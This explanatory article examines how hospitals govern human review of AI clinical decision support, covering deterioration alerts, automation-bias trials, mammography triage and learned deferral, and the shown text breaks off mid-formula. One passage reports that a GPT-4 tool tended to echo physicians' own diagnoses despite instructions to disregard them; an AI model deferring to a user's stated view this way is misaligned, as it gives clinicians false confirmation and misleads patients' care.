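# Participatory governance of human oversight in AI clinical decision support

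## AI decision support and the forms of human oversight

In participatory governance of human oversight in AI clinical decision support, the people affected by medical software help decide when a person must check its output. Hospitals use such software to flag patients who are getting worse, read images and suggest diagnoses. An intervention rule is an institution's written policy on which outputs a person reviews, how soon, and whether that person may overrule the software. The affected parties are those whose care, access, work or responsibilities the software may change, including patients, carers, nurses and doctors. They may advise on the rule, help make it, or have the power to make it themselves.

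Human oversight here means monitoring an AI system with both the knowledge and the authority to question, overrule or stop it. This definition excludes a nurse who can see that a score is wrong but is not allowed to act on it, and a manager who can switch the system off but cannot tell when it is failing.

Clinical decision support predates AI and includes tools that don't use it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these programs it regulates as medical devices, lists tools such as alerts, reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a given condition), and diagnostic support. AI decision support is the subset that uses machine learning or a language model to give clinicians or patients case-specific information or advice about care.

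AI decision support tools produce different kinds of output, and the differences matter to a reviewer. A predictive score is a number attached to an event that either happens or does not, such as a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so a hospital can compare a year of scores with a year of transfers and count the errors. It can also move the threshold, the score at which the required action changes. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, returns sentences, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a draft treatment plan or an answer to a doctor's question. Often there is no single number on which to set a threshold, and the answer can name the right disease for the wrong reasons or recommend a sensible drug but omit the patient's allergy. The examples in the FDA guidance show a similar difference in output, whatever the underlying technique. One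 program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Another drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a clinician should review, revise and finalise.

### A deterioration alert at Stanford

Stanford Hospital in California uses a score of the simpler kind, and its alert will serve as the running example. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, combines 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record into a number from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. A higher number means a higher predicted risk that the patient will die in hospital, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient worsens. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention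 for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), when the number reaches 65, the software sends the patient's nurse and physician an alert instructing them to hold a huddle, a short meeting with a checklist of possible causes. They are to consider preventive steps but are not required to take any particular one.

Gallo and colleagues measured the effect by comparing patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, reasoning that a one-point difference is close to chance. At the threshold, the alert and huddle were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small, and the interval included zero when the comparison extended more than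 nine points either side of 65. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, with an interval too wide to rule out a benefit or a harm. The result applies to the model, alert and huddle combined, and only to patients near the threshold.

The evidence on deaths is better for a different tool, the CONCERN Early Warning System, which uses machine learning. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned which of 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, received the tool. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in those units and 0.95% in the others. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the tool works from what nurses write in the record. Human judgment therefore enters the system before any reviewer sees an alert.

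### Missed cases and false alarms

A tool that flags patients who may have a condition can make two kinds of error. A missed case is a patient who has the condition but is not flagged, and a false alarm is a patient who is flagged but does not have it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag.

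If a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity were used on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition, it would flag 40 of the 50 and miss 10. Of the 950 patients without the condition, it would correctly leave 855 unflagged and wrongly flag 95.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

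Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct. This percentage, the positive predictive value, is the one a nurse experiences, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same tool would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

Real scores perform close to the invented one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient deteriorated, meaning they died on the ward or were transferred from it to intensive care. At its high-risk threshold, eCART, a machine-learning score, flagged 46,682 stays and caught 76% of the deteriorations. About 27% of the flagged stays were true cases, and the specificity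 works out to about 90%. The Epic index performed worse. At a threshold of 54, it caught 54% of the deteriorations, and its median warning time was one hour, compared with eleven hours for eCART, counting missed cases as zero. NEWS, a points score that staff can add up without a computer, also performed better than the Epic index.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. The 76% sensitivity for eCART refers to whole stays, during which the score had many chances to cross the threshold. When Edelson and colleagues instead checked whether deterioration followed within 24 hours of a single reading, sensitivity at the same threshold was 42.5%.

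A higher alert threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed deteriorations. In the Yale data, the Epic index caught 82% of deteriorations at a threshold of 41 but flagged a third of all stays; at 54 it flagged about a tenth of stays and missed nearly half of the deteriorations. Stanford chose 65 after a local check found that, at that threshold, about a fifth of alerts were correct and the tool caught about a fifth of the events it was meant to predict. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index, but the best score at which to act remains unclear. More data would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, because someone still has to decide how many unnecessary bedside checks are acceptable to catch one deteriorating patient.

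### Three forms of oversight

The usual way to classify oversight is by where a person stands in relation to the action. AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, sets out three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews the output and approves it before anything happens.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in.
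- With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts, and nobody reviews the individual case. Staff may still audit its results in bulk.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the level of risk. They recommend keeping a human in the loop for clinical decision support, because a person's judgment in real time can prevent harm there. They reserve supervision from outside the loop for low-risk work such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials, where the software passes the reports it cannot handle to a person. They add the term "human in command" for ultimate authority over the system. The framework is a general proposal that they applied to examples from published literature but did not test in a hospital.

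Which label fits a real alert depends on the action being considered. At Stanford, no one approves the alert before it goes out, but no treatment follows until a nurse and a doctor have decided on it, so treatment has a human in the loop. Gallo and colleagues give characteristics for 9,896 patients, of whom 771 reached the threshold of 65. For the other 9,125, the software in effect decided that no huddle was needed, and the rule didn't require anyone to check that decision. Their nurses and doctors continued to see them as usual, but any missed cases were in this group.

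RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, uses the same index but requires less human approval at the start. When a patient enters the highest-risk category, the software directly notifies the rapid response team, whose specialists then judge whether the patient needs anything more. The group reports that mortality among high-risk patients in its 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in those hospitals over the same period, and the researchers credit staff training and the notifications along with the software.

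Approval in advance also takes time. The FDA guidance treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions differently from other decision support because a clinician is unlikely to have time to independently examine the basis of a recommendation. The same practical difficulty arises on any ward where the warning comes an hour before the event.

Some writers doubt that the person in the loop does much good even when there is time. A *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in *Who's really in the loop* (2026) by the health-information forum HIFA, argues that review often shrinks to a cursory approval under time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a *JAMA* essay of August 2026 argues that where AI alone consistently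 outperforms people alone, adding a person to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) points to complex medical reasoning tasks on which language models alone can outperform people with access to the same models, though it grants that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The *JAMA* argument seems to fit deterioration alerts poorly, since the nurse can see and talk to the patient and the index has only the record.

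### AMIA's four loops

AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* holds that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because a clinician has so little information in a single encounter. It calls for involving people at other points too, and divides human involvement into four loops.

In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build the tool and give continuing feedback. The clinical loop covers who receives the output at the point of care, how the software presents it, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it. In the governance loop, an institution decides what to deploy and where, who approves it, what evidence to require and which trade-offs to accept. The learning loop begins after deployment. Someone must monitor accuracy and fairness, manage updates, take responsibility when the model changes, and watch for drift, which is a change in performance caused by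 changes in patients, data or practice.

Stanford's huddle is part of the clinical loop, while its choice of 65 as the alert threshold is part of the governance loop. A nurse who answers an alert works under a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that other people accepted months earlier. However carefully she responds, patients whom the threshold excludes will not trigger an alert.

These proposed positions set out what AMIA, a professional society, wants from policymakers. They are not evidence that hospitals with all four loops have better results. AMIA names patients and clinicians as participants but does not specify how much power either group should have.

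### Degrees of participation

That power comes in degrees. In consultation, the hospital asks affected parties for their views but decides by itself and may set their advice aside. In shared decision-making, the hospital and the affected parties decide together, and the hospital cannot adopt a rule on its own. The term here refers to making rules that will apply to everyone, rather than its usual clinical meaning of a doctor and a patient choosing a treatment. With delegated power, the hospital hands a defined decision to a body of affected parties and commits to carrying out the result, within limits such as the law and the budget.

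Suppose the nurses on a ward want the threshold raised, because huddles over false alarms take them away from other patients, while former patients and their families want it lowered. Under consultation, management hears both groups and then chooses the threshold. If the decision is shared, the threshold stays the same until the parties agree on a new one or settle it by a vote that binds the hospital. A panel with delegated power sets the threshold itself, and management has to staff the resulting huddles. Asking what happens when a patient representative says no is a more reliable way to identify the arrangement than going by the committee's name. A representative on an "oversight board" that only makes recommendations is being consulted.

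### What an intervention rule must answer

Whoever holds the power, an alert is only the first part of a rule for how they use it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year trial in which ward alerts prompted a review that staff were free to skip. The software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 admissions, and clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of the flagged patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests were rarer among these patients than among the other flagged patients, but even after statistical adjustment, the difference may partly reflect which patients clinicians chose to see.

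A complete oversight rule specifies which cases go to a person, which person, when, and with what information and authority. The two hospital systems that use the Epic index set these terms as follows.

| Question | Stanford, from Gallo and colleagues | RWJBarnabas Health |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases? | Score of 65 or more, except patients receiving comfort care only | Highest-risk category |
| Which reviewer? | The patient's own nurse and physician | The rapid response team |
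| When? | After an automatic alert at the threshold | After an automatic notification at the threshold |
| With what information? | The alert, the patient's record and a checklist of possible causes | The notification and the patient's record, which displays the score |
| With what authority? | To consider preventive action, with no step required | To assess the patient and decide on further intervention |

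Each answer affects the others. A reviewer from outside the ward knows the patient less well and so needs more information. If the software typically gives an hour's warning, leaving the review to the next ward round means, in practice, that there is no review. The FDA guidance recommends that software show the clinician any missing or unexpected input values, since a score based on a mistyped blood pressure looks like any other score.

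Clinicians' formal authority to overrule an AI tool may also be hard to use. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. She is free to disagree, but she must then document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and if the tool proves right, the patient comes to harm. If she accepts the output, she has to do none of this, even though the patient could receive unnecessary care.

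## When human review catches AI errors and when it fails

The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule ran into difficulty late in her review, when she had to choose between her own judgment and the AI's. Reviews can also fail earlier. A nurse who answers a deterioration alert at Stanford, for example, goes through five steps:

1. She notices the alert.
2. She forms her own judgment of how ill the patient is.
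3. She compares that judgment with the score.
4. She and the physician decide what to believe and what the patient needs.
5. They act, for example by ordering a test or calling the rapid response team.

### Where a review can break down

The first step fails when there is nothing to notice because the AI missed a case, or when staff have stopped paying attention. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) describes "AI fatigue" among physicians who have seen so many false alarms that they deliberately ignore new ones. At Stanford's threshold, about four alerts in five are false, so a nurse there has some reason to expect the next one to be false.

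Forming a separate judgment takes time. Van Voorst cites research on judges who were supposed to read each case file, reach a conclusion and then compare it with a computer's suggestion. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the suggestion without reading the file. That evidence comes from courts, but a doctor with a full waiting room can also accept a suggestion without reviewing the case first.

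To compare their own judgment with the software's, reviewers need to know something about how the software reached its answer. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at other hospitals. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the algorithm had learned to detect features of the first hospital's physical environment. A doctor elsewhere who saw only its answer for one patient could not have known this.

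Automation bias affects the decision itself. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial of physicians using ChatGPT, lists several likely contributors, including long shifts, overconfidence in technology, a feeling that responsibility is shared, and cognitive offloading (leaving the thinking to the machine). Fear of blame can also lead clinicians to defer to the tool. Toro-Tobon points out that an endocrinologist who overrides the tool risks liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool is right.

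A correct decision helps the patient only if someone can carry it out. For example, a nurse may rightly conclude that a patient with a low score needs intensive care but have no way to get a doctor to the bedside.

### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial that tested how much planted errors in AI recommendations affect physicians' diagnoses. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers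 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

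The damage in the affected cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. Half of the advice given to the second group was sound, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. The error rate of one case in two was also artificial, and gave participants more chances to become suspicious than they would have on a ward where the software is usually right.

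The effect also appeared in earlier experiments with AI other than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews those in which people's accuracy in reading medical images fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

Showing physicians a model's reasoning may not help them find its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test of this with rare blood disorders. Physicians answered once alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the model was no help.

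Information about the AI's accuracy did help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also a preprint, reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families.

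The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both cues together, the trial cannot show which one mattered. The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could make physicians' review worse. Still, the result is evidence that changing what reviewers see can improve their review, at least with written cases.

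### The clinician, the AI and both together

Reviewers need to correct an AI tool's errors without overruling it when it is right. Suppose a tool gives the correct answer in 90 of 100 cases. If a reviewer corrects five of its ten errors but wrongly changes six of its correct answers, the total falls to 89, one fewer than without review.

In general, if the tool is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, accuracy after review is

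*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of the tool's answers that are correct, *c* is the proportion of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the proportion of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. If the tool is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *s*. If it is right 60% of the time, *c* need only be more than one and a half times *s*. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true, but it explains how a competent doctor could make a good tool's results worse.

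In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues report a late-2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had developed for the purpose, had a median score of 92%.

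In the statistical comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had no access to it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30. The physicians who used it also scored well below it, so their answers missed most of what the model could contribute. Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting may be part of the reason.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better design would close the gap. They used the same cases and scoring method with 70 physicians. Their customised GPT-4 produced its own assessment, set it beside the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group of physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise.

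| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The large gap did not reappear. AI alone still scored highest, but not significantly higher than the physicians who used it. Their performance may still have differed, since Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about ten points between the two ways of working. If physicians and the AI were catching each other's mistakes, one would hope to see the physicians outscore the AI alone, but neither group did. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who later revised, so some of their seven-point gain could have come from taking a second look.

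Some physicians were also misled. In the 146 cases in which the physician answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Many writers on automation bias advise clinicians to form an opinion before looking at the AI's. Sánchez includes this step in his description of well-judged reliance, but as a concept, not a tested method. The trial offers little support for this advice, since physicians who saw the AI's assessment first did 8.9 percentage points better on diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right in these cases, so being swayed by it usually helped. If the cases had contained planted errors like those used in Pakistan, the same influence might well have done harm.

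Asking the AI second also created a problem for the comparison, because the physicians pasted their own answers into the system with the case and the AI tended to agree with them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation may only be seeing her own opinion repeated. A hospital could avoid this by having the software complete its assessment from the patient's record before it receives the doctor's.

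All these trials used written cases in which someone else had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the important facts. This format favours a language model and leaves out much of what a clinician contributes.

### Skill after a period of AI use

A reviewer's judgment could also get worse with disuse. The evidence so far comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live image. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, a common type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% after they had been using it routinely. A change in the patients or the workload could have caused some of that fall, and Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further research.

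A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
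|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, adjusting for differences between patients. But the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the earlier study. Every doctor went through the three periods in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden an effect. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last period.

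The two studies leave it unclear whether routine use of AI erodes skill, and they concern doctors who learned to do colonoscopies without it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues worry more about trainees who use AI from the start and may never acquire the skill to spot its mistakes.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that meaningful oversight takes more than putting a clinician in the process. According to Duke Health's summary of their proposal, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build in these conditions at every stage, from buying a tool to retiring it.

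The conditions match the points at which a review can break down, and a review probably could not work reliably without all of them. It is less certain that they are sufficient. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and averaged more than 12 minutes per case. They had complete authority over their answers and could intervene just by writing down a different diagnosis. Planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points.

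They had no sign of which recommendations were wrong. "Knowledge of the system" therefore has to include more than a general understanding of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says the clinician should understand the tool's intended use and the ways it fails, and be able to inspect the clinical information behind its output. The traffic-light trial goes further by giving a warning about the individual case.

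The authority to overrule the software is also easy to confuse with the practical ability to do so. A hospital may allow a doctor to reject the software's reading of a scan, but if it has cut the number of radiologists because it expects the software to do the first reading, the doctor may have nobody to ask for a second one. The gastroenterology paper includes the ability to carry on safely when the system is unavailable, which requires both staff and skill.

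### Can redesign answer the critics?

Van Voorst doubts that hospitals can meet these conditions by asking more of their staff. Her commentary draws on roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms, and with 35 ethicists and software engineers. The discussions were part of a five-year anthropological project with fieldwork in six countries. She reports what participants told her and did not measure how well they reviewed AI output.

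She argues that clinicians are not independent of the software they oversee, since even an alarm they ignore affects their behavior. They trained in medicine, and a few short courses will not make them experts in computation. A Dutch cardiologist told her that colleagues attend AI training just to meet a requirement, while thinking about their next patient. Hospitals expect AI to save time, yet it gives staff new work such as checking false alarms. Younger doctors may also have less chance to develop the intuition they would need to challenge AI.

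Better design can partly address this. Ong and colleagues think an ordinary clinician needs to know which factors contributed to a risk score, but not how a neural network works, and they caution that overly detailed explanations can create unwarranted trust. They also borrow from aviation, where pilots must regularly practise in simulators, and propose that clinicians do some of their work without AI, rehearse cases in which it fails and face occasional unannounced breaks from it. All of these proposals would take up staff time. Van Voorst's own example of successful adaptation also took staff time, because nurses who moved from home visits to video calls arranged extra follow-up, knowing they would no longer see the unwashed dishes that had been a sign a patient was struggling.

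In a *Lancet* viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight more symbolic than substantive. HIFA's summary gives two reasons besides the pressures on clinicians: AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale, and a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will not detect harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

Calling individual reviewers' work "symbolic" seems too strong. In the Pakistani trial, physicians were offered ChatGPT advice that contained planted errors in half the cases, yet they chose the correct diagnosis in 76% of all cases. If they had copied all the advice, and each planted error concerned the main diagnosis, they would have been right in about half the cases at most. Some avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT, but that was also a use of their own judgment.

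Unequal error rates between patient groups are harder to address by redesigning the reviewer's screen. If a tool misses heart disease slightly more often in older women from one minority group, a doctor who sees two such patients a month will not notice, so someone has to compare results across hundreds of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to redesign the institution by treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use those systems.

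Price agrees that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate medical AI, and he would rely on them less. In the short term, he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI tools as independent products that can work safely with little clinical supervision, and experts to audit random samples of the tools' output. He thinks this would particularly help places with few doctors, where careful review is least realistic.

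The trials in which AI alone matched or outperformed physicians using it support Price as far as written cases go, but they do not show that a language model could take a history from a confused patient. His proposal also depends on testing that is often missing. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers found that it performed poorly. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Clinicians had not detected the problem in routine use. This is a good argument for audits, but auditing a sample cannot protect patients whose cases are not in it, and a doctor who can see that the output makes no sense is still useful to them.

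### What an intervention rule must provide

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that an institution should specify who reviews, when they do it, what information and authority they have, and how they record the review. The trials suggest what some of these requirements should be.

The rule should reserve time for review and limit how many cases one person checks. If the hospital counts on AI to shorten appointments, it should not also count the minutes saved as review time. The reviewer should see the patient's information alongside the output, and should know which data are missing and what the tool's known weaknesses are. If the hospital has tested a warning that flags when an answer may be wrong, the reviewer should see that too. If the rule calls for two opinions, the clinician should form one without seeing the software's output, and the software should not receive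 the clinician's opinion as input. Otherwise, agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right.

Overriding the tool should take no more paperwork than accepting its recommendation. The endocrinologist now has to give a reason for leaving a benign cyst alone, but she can order an unnecessary biopsy without giving one. The rule could require a one-line reason in both cases and state that the hospital will support a reasonable override. It also needs to specify whom she can call for a second opinion and what staff should do when the software is off. Regular work without AI is a sensible precaution while the evidence on skill loss remains divided.

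None of this will let a clinician see a fault that appears only across many patients. The rule has to make someone else responsible for finding such faults, with access to the combined results and the authority to suspend the tool.

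## Rules that decide which cases a person reviews

Careful review takes time, so a hospital usually cannot carefully review every case and needs an intervention rule to select which ones a person reviews. There are five common ways to select cases, and many institutions combine several.

| Kind of rule | What starts the review | Who acts | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | The software produces an output | A clinician, who must approve it | High volume turns approval into a formality |
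| Review by risk or uncertainty | A score crosses a threshold, or the model is unsure | The treating clinician or a specialist | Dangerous cases with reassuring scores get less review or none |
| Review by type of task | The output concerns a listed task, drug or patient group | A clinician qualified for that task | The list treats very different patients alike |
| Full review at launch, then sampling | At first every output, later a random share | Clinicians, then auditors | Rare errors don't show up in the first batch, or begin after it |
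| Review on request | A patient or clinician asks | A clinician with authority to change the decision | People who don't know that something is wrong don't ask |

When a person must review every output, each approval may involve very little checking. Prescription renewals already have this problem without AI. According to the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state agency that supervises AI trials in Utah, primary care practices often handle renewals as a queue. A covering clinician approves each request after a limited look at recent blood tests or changes in the patient's health. The office acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how thorough these reviews are.

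A rule can also require a second reviewer. When AI starts a new treatment, such as an acne cream, two independent physicians must at first approve every prescription, according to the same office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This doubles the cost, and the second physician adds little if she tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

The choice of rule also depends on whether the software returns a score or text. Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, proposes different controls for each. For predictive tools, Ko emphasises thresholds and the burden of alerts. For generative tools, Ko emphasises limits on the tasks they may do, human verification, and restrictions on writing to the record or acting alone.

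### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a rule that reserved the second reading for the images with the highest risk scores. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

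The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were missed at screening, and others grew after the mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

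| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, which explains AusDoc's headline. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. The gain in sensitivity is firmer evidence of benefit (p = 0.031).

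ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites two earlier results, a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload and a 29% rise in cancer detection. Since radiologists still read every mammogram at least once, such a rule could save at most about half the work, and MASAI came close to that limit.

The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without it, but AI support led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI support, some of the extra cancers might have been found after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate does not show how many belong to each group.

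A woman with a score of 9 had no second radiologist to catch what the first one missed. The trial suggests that this did not greatly increase missed cancers overall, but it tested the triage rule and the detection support together, so the result cannot be attributed to the rule alone. It also did not compare 10 with other cut-offs. A cut-off of 9 would have given more women a second reading but would have taken more of radiologists' time. Gommers and colleagues do not state in the abstract who chose the cut-off or whether women invited for screening had any part in the choice.

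### Graded alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary and urgent care centres in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. The tool gives graded alerts that prompt clinicians to review their own decisions. The grade determines how prominent each alert is, so someone has to set more than one threshold. If too many alerts carry the highest grade, clinicians learn to ignore it.

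*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's earlier system of decision trees in the electronic record, which gave reminders for some common conditions but could not cover the variety of problems that clinicians met in a day. Penda then tried an early language-model assistant and found some qualitative improvements in care. The trial also convinced its team that the tool had to intervene at key decision points without causing alert fatigue.

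An alert's grade is only as accurate as the model's assessment. If the model and the clinician are wrong about a drug in the same way, the clinician's mistake will not trigger a strong alert, however carefully the designers chose the grades.

Penda's quality team led the tool's development and testing, and saw a need to work closely with the clinicians who would use it, with the stated purpose of increasing uptake. Clinicians can do a lot to make an alert useful in this way without having any power over when it interrupts them.

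### Training a model to defer

In learned deferral, developers train a system to decide which cases to leave to a person, so they don't have to choose a threshold by hand. They need past cases for which they know the right answer, the model's answer and the answer a clinician gave independently. Each case the system keeps adds one penalty point if the model was wrong. Each case it defers adds a fixed amount *k* for the clinician's time, plus one point if the clinician was wrong. Training adjusts the system to make the total penalty as small as possible.

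If *m* is the probability that the model is right about a given case and *h* the probability that the clinician is right, the best policy is to defer when

*h* − *k* > *m*.

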